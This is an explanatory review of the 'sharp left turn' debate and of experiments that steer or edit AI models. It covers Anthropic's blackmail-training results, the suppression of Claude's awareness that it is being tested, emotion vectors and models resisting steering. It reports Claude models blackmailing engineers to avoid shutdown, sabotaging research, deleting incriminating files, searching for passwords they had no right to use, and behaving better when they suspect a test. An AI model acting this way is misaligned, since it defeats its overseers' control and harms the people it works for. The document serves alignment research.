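Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope has left out half of what makes progress possible. Besides passing on ideas, people have to tell the good ones from the bad and keep building on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data from outside. Byrnes expects AIs to become able to do this in every field, which is what he means by the sharp left turn.

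He agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, so he tells a story about an intelligent designer instead. A demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to spread their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food, and tests them in the Africa of the time. When she returns in 2025, people are drinking Coca-Cola, taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring video games indoors. Their brains are the same, but their inventions have put them in situations she never tested.

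Ev was also away the whole time, which AI developers don't have to be. Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, think, contrary to Soares, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. People can easily have opinions about things they don't know how to do. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but knows he is against making one. An AI that has learned people's preferences could likewise apply them to plans far beyond its current abilities, and ask when unsure.

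Byrnes thinks this works as long as people check the AI's discoveries and can give feedback on them. He is much less confident about an AI that makes one discovery after another on its own, since each discovery may change what its goals seem to require. He is mostly pessimistic, but considers it an open question whether good motives would survive.

### How exact a goal has to be

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for arguing mainly that an AI's goals won't generalize perfectly, when they only need to generalize well enough. An image classifier doesn't recognise cats the way people do, and some doctored pictures can fool it, but it still labels most new photographs of cats correctly. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", something slightly different from honesty, and still refuse to lie whenever it mattered. It would also have learned what honesty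 means early in its training, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made them care about.

Carlsmith accepts that a small error could be disastrous in an AI that maximizes some long-term outcome. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject certain actions outright. In the hospital example, a rule against falsifying records would remove that option before the AI compared expected utilities, so even the AI with the wrong utility function would choose treatment A. The rule would still work if the AI's idea of falsification were slightly wrong. But he acknowledges that a determined planner may find the nearest bad option that the rule doesn't cover, which is Yudkowsky's worry about patches.

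Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's answer from the book's online supplement. They write that today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could keep dangerous options from an AI while making it more capable, then train and test it at its new level before giving it any. Christiano likewise expects training to continue as intelligence gradually increases. Their plan depends on developers controlling when the AI improves. It would fail if the AI learned a great deal on the job, as Byrnes expects AIs to do, unless developers kept stopping it to check it.

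### Evidence so far

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about today's AIs. Millions of people use these systems in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. They argue that if we dismiss good behaviour because the AI might be pretending, the same reasoning would condemn a colleague who brings in home-made cookies.

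Soares had answered a similar charge in 2022. He named in advance some results that he wouldn't count against his view, such as language models answering moral questions well. He expected AIs to do better on measures of alignment before the turn, and he expected this to create a false sense of security. He admitted that his view has an "inconvenient property": sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected had already arrived.

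He also said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AIs passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He didn't say which thresholds, only that he hoped to know them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him too, though too late to be useful. His view is therefore testable in principle, but without specified thresholds, nobody else can say when it has failed.

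Capabilities have risen enormously since then. In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, and AI has since proved several famous ones. Nothing publicly known looks like the predicted break, in which alignment collapses as skills leap ahead. This should count somewhat against Soares's view, especially for people who expected the break early. But he expected it once one AI could more or less single-handedly threaten the world, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* said in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. Byrnes also points out that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof perfectly and nothing similar exists for law or business.

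Developers have also kept correcting each new generation of models, so no goal has yet had to survive a large rise in capability without further correction. The closest experiments test whether good behaviour learned in one kind of situation carries over to another, which is easier.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

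| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with ethical reasons in the answers | 29 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was very unlike the tests, since Claude only discussed a user's dilemma, whereas in the tests it had to act itself. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In other experiments, training on documents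 about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Training on cases like the tests did not improve results on the separate audit. This looks a lot like the local patches of point 14, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

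Whether alignment carries over depends heavily on how developers teach it, and the sceptics are wrong if they think it never does. It may still be unusual for it to carry over. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly.

Anthropic also tested whether the improvements would last. It took several versions of a smaller model, some better aligned than others, and trained them all further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The better-aligned versions remained better aligned than the others throughout. But that training was meant to make the models harmless, so it was unlikely to undo the improvements. A harder test would be to teach a model a value, make it much more capable with no further alignment training, and then audit it.

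## What have experiments that steer AI systems shown?

Researchers have been changing AIs from the inside for several years, first in small networks and more recently in some of the most capable models. They have changed a fact a model had stored, the place an agent walks to, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it, and something like a model's mood.

### How a steering vector works

Most of these experiments use a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the usual recipe. Researchers run the model on N texts that express some concept and M texts that lack it, and record the activations h at the same place in the network each time. Then they average each set and subtract:

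v = (1/N) Σ h(with the concept) − (1/M) Σ h(without it).

When the model writes a new answer, researchers replace h with h + αv at each step, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and researchers want a vector for the model's sense that it is in a test. Two prompts that mention a test produce (3, 2) and (5, 0). Two similar prompts about ordinary work produce (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference between them, v, is (3, 0). If a later prompt produces (4, 2), subtracting v gives (1, 2). The first activation is now typical of ordinary work, and the second, which is unrelated to tests, is unchanged.

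If the researchers had used only the first prompt from each set, v would have been (2, 2), and subtracting it would have changed the second number as well. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced this kind of noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair.

Once researchers stop adding the steering vector, the model behaves as it did before. An edit to the weights, by contrast, remains until somebody trains or edits the model again.

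### Moving the Eiffel Tower

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known model editing method. ROME's most famous edit made GPT-J, an open language model, write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that ROME treats one of the network's grids of weights, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the pattern of activations for the subject, here the Eiffel Tower. ROME works out a value r that would lead the model to answer "Rome", and adds a correction Δ to the weights so that

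(W + Δ)k ≈ r.

In another two-number example, the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0, 1). The value (1, 0) means Paris and (0, 1) means Rome. If the rows of W are (1, 1) and (0, 0), W maps both keys to Paris. Changing the rows to (0, 1) and (1, 0) moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and leaves the Louvre in Paris. But it also changes the value for a building whose key is halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), from Paris to half Paris and half Rome. Editing the value for one key can change the values for any other keys that overlap with it.

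Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each edit changes only one fact, and in only one direction. A model that learns a new answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" may still give the old answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. They also acknowledge that an edited model invents plausible new facts to go with the change. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares a model's internal features before and after the Paris-to-Rome change. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared, so the change affected much more than the one word.

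ROME also seemed to show that finding something in a network tells you where to edit it, because its inventors had first traced where the model stored its facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit at the traced spot doesn't show that the spot was necessary or the best one. When the study compared layers, the tracing results barely predicted which layer would be best to edit. This weakens the hope that reading a goal will show where to change it. The finding is also slightly encouraging, because an editor who can succeed in several places may not need to find the exact one.

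### Two small agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect a goal-directed agent. Other researchers had trained its network, which had 3.5 million weights, to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The team could predict which with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, whereas always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. Even this tiny network had learned two goals, and the situation helped determine which one it pursued.

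The network has 128 grids of activations about halfway through, 32,768 numbers in all, and 11 of the grids tracked the cheese. When the team set a single number in one grid to 5.5, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This only partly worked. The agent sometimes ignored the edit, and the team had trouble steering it far from its usual route to the corner. On a score for how readily it walked straight to a chosen square, it averaged 0.647 when the team edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which means that parts of the network the team hadn't found were also tracking the cheese.

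They also made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner, by contrast, attracted the agent to that corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

Mini and colleagues call the network's goals "retargetable", but they also found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the agent from seeing the cheese. An agent still wants cheese when it is wrong about where the cheese is, which means that much of what they changed was closer to a belief than to a goal.

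The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes a direct attempt at retargeting an agent with about 5 million weights. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft where players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The author trained probes, simple formulas that predict the agent's current aim from its activations. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations, because the situation usually made the next sensible step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

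Changing the weights worked better. The author trained the agent further with a reward for only one thing, such as killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well as the specially trained version. Changes to the weights would also last. But each goal had its own set of weights, and the author found no common set that could point the agent at any chosen goal. The post concludes that the agent had partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-range planning.

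This is what Soares would expect of an early mind, though an agent this small is weak evidence about large ones. The author thinks agents built on language models may be easier to retarget, because their training text describes almost any goal people might want to give them. The post also mentions a different small agent that, unlike the first, plans ahead by searching from both ends of a problem. It could not be retargeted because its environment offers only one goal, whereas the first agent had many possible goals.

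### Making Claude less suspicious

By 2025, Anthropic was using steering to check its most capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost perfectly in tests of its behaviour, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. To find out whether it behaved well only because it suspected this, researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent the suspicion and subtracted them, one at a time, while the model ran. Four of the vectors each came from a single pair of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The other ten were features from sparse autoencoders.

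Anthropic reported the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which it published with the model. "Honeypots" are made-up situations that tempt the model to do something wrong.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered | Older Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
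| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but most raised misbehaviour only to 5% or less, and some did not raise it at all. Subtracting ten random features of the same size produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model did not by itself explain the increases. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the finished model's good behaviour depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested and partly on real improvement.

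The researchers changed the model's belief about the situation, and only while they kept subtracting the vector. When the vector was too strong, the model wrote nonsense, so they tuned the strength by hand and excluded garbled answers. Subtler damage is harder to exclude. In one honeypot, the steered model did its routine chores and then deleted some incriminating files without comment. Anthropic suggests that the model may have stopped considering the ethics of its actions, or that the steering may have made it reason slightly worse.

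Later experiments had similar results. According to *The Story So Far*, Anthropic used a newer method to suppress every concept related to fakeness that it could find in Sonnet 4.5, and the model's rate of blackmail in a test with a fictional scenario rose from 0% to 7%. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that suppressing an early version's awareness that it was being tested moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. The model's tendencies to seek power or preserve itself changed little.

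### Moods with surprising effects

Anthropic has also made vectors for emotions, without assuming that the model feels anything. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Adding an emotion vector while the model processed an option changed how much it preferred that option. Of the experiments on Claude described here, this comes closest to changing the model's goals, although a preference between two activities is very different from a goal that it plans towards.

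The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that amplifying a "despair" vector made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone, and that amplifying a "calm" vector made it less likely to. An obvious idea is to keep an AI calm all the time.

The Mythos Preview experiments suggest this could backfire. Anthropic collected real transcripts in which Claude, working as a programmer, had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive act and let an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there, with and without steering. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it more destructive, while vectors for frustration, paranoia, and character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made it less so. The reason seems to be that positive moods led the model to act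 at once, while negative ones led it to stop and think more often, which usually made it notice the risk.

The researchers also steered Mythos Preview on a task where it had searched for passwords it had no right to use. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, often because the model stopped and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model did the task by ordinary means and never considered the passwords. In some other situations, a moderate boost made misbehaviour more common and a stronger boost made it less common. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden act and the idea that it is bad. A researcher can therefore label a feature correctly and still not know whether to amplify or suppress it to reduce misbehaviour.

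Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the emotion vectors represent emotions. They may instead track situations that people tend to describe in emotional terms, such as running out of options. Peiris points out that it is otherwise hard to reconcile Anthropic's finding that desperation rises before the model cheats on a task with its finding that negative emotions in general seem to prevent destructive acts. In Anthropic's earlier work, adding the desperation vector made Sonnet 4.5 cheat more without making its writing sound desperate. If Peiris is right, a calm vector could change how a model sounds without changing what it does.

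### Models that resist

Steering sometimes stops working while the vector is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain everyday subjects and amplified an unrelated feature throughout each answer. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again on probability. The second attempt was much better but still included a stray reference to the physics of light.

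Llama-3.3-70B recovered like this in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues can't conclude that larger size makes models resist steering more, because the models they compared also differ in design and training. The model doesn't need to detect the steering to correct itself. When the team gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself even more often, so off-topic text seems to be the main trigger for restarts. After restarting, the model stayed on topic better than the team could explain by the on-topic words it had just written.

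Llama-3.3-70B did not visibly recover from steering in over 96% of its answers, and the researchers had steered only the topic of those answers. But they warn that the ability to recover from steering could both protect a model against tampering and undo steering meant to make it safer, because the model cannot distinguish between the two.

### What the sceptics have said, and what their arguments imply

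Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their main objections in 2022, before most of this work. Soares has since commented on steering in *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, an interview published by Rutt about the 2025 book. He brought up an experiment in which turning up one feature made Claude 3 Sonnet keep talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) also describes this experiment. Soares thinks that being able to hold that feature at a high value shows little understanding of the mind around it.

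Rutt asked whether people might learn to understand and adjust these networks well enough to matter. Soares said he was "very skeptical" because models are growing faster than people's understanding of them. He gave the example of Sydney, the early Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a journalist and tried to break up his marriage. Soares thinks Sydney was perhaps a hundred times smaller than current models, yet he had seen no paper explaining in detail why it behaved that way. Yudkowsky was more positive about Transluce's repair of a model's arithmetic, but he also stressed how elementary the repair was.

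Soares's test is about explanation, and steering can be useful without an explanation. The stronger reasons not to extrapolate from these experiments come from the 2022 arguments, although neither he nor Yudkowsky has explicitly applied those arguments to them. One reason is that hardly any of the experiments changed a goal. They mostly changed beliefs, moods and topics, and the copied weights in Craftax only changed reflexes.

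To make a vector from contrasting prompts, someone also has to know what prompts to write. That is easy for a concept like "this is a test", but if Yudkowsky is right that an advanced AI's most important concepts won't match human ones, nobody will know what prompts to write for those concepts. Sparse autoencoders can find features without such prompts, but a person or another AI still has to recognise what each feature means.

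Researchers also chose and tuned these vectors by trying them and watching what the model did. This was safe because a failed attempt only produced a bad transcript. Yudkowsky's warning about local patches concerns an AI that could overpower its developers, who would have to get the vector right without such trials.

A steering vector may not keep its effect as the model changes. When Anthropic studied Mythos Preview's training, it found that the effects of individual features often changed over the later stages. That training was far less drastic than a sharp left turn would be. Developers could make new vectors after each round of training, but they would have to know that the old ones had stopped working. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that even within one model, many steering methods are unreliable and often fail outside the setting they were made for.

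### Steering at scale

Even so, steering has kept working as models have grown. Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, describes a demonstration in which the company Goodfire steered Kimi K2 while it was running. Kimi K2 is a Chinese model with about a trillion weights, nearly 300,000 times as many as the maze agent. Goodfire switched a feature for Gen-Z slang on and off without breaking the model's ability to use tools. Goodfire was demonstrating its own technology, and slang is a matter of style, but the demonstration does show that size alone doesn't prevent steering.

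Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues that greater capability has made this research easier. He was impressed that Anthropic could influence Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting the activations for a single pair of prompts, when years of more ambitious reverse engineering had produced nothing as useful. He says nobody could have done the experiment a year earlier, because models were not yet good enough at recognising tests. Soares imagined a brain scanner that failed just when the thoughts became interesting, but in this case the simplest tool could still find test awareness once models had developed it.

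Nanda describes the results slightly more favorably than Anthropic does. He says the vectors seemed to stop Sonnet 4.5 from thinking it was in a test. Anthropic's system card shows only that the model mentioned tests less and sometimes behaved worse, and nobody knows how much it still suspected it was being tested.

Anthropic's newer models also show that researchers can detect a problem inside a model before they have fixed it. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. Its internal activity indicates that it knows it is overstepping when it does so.
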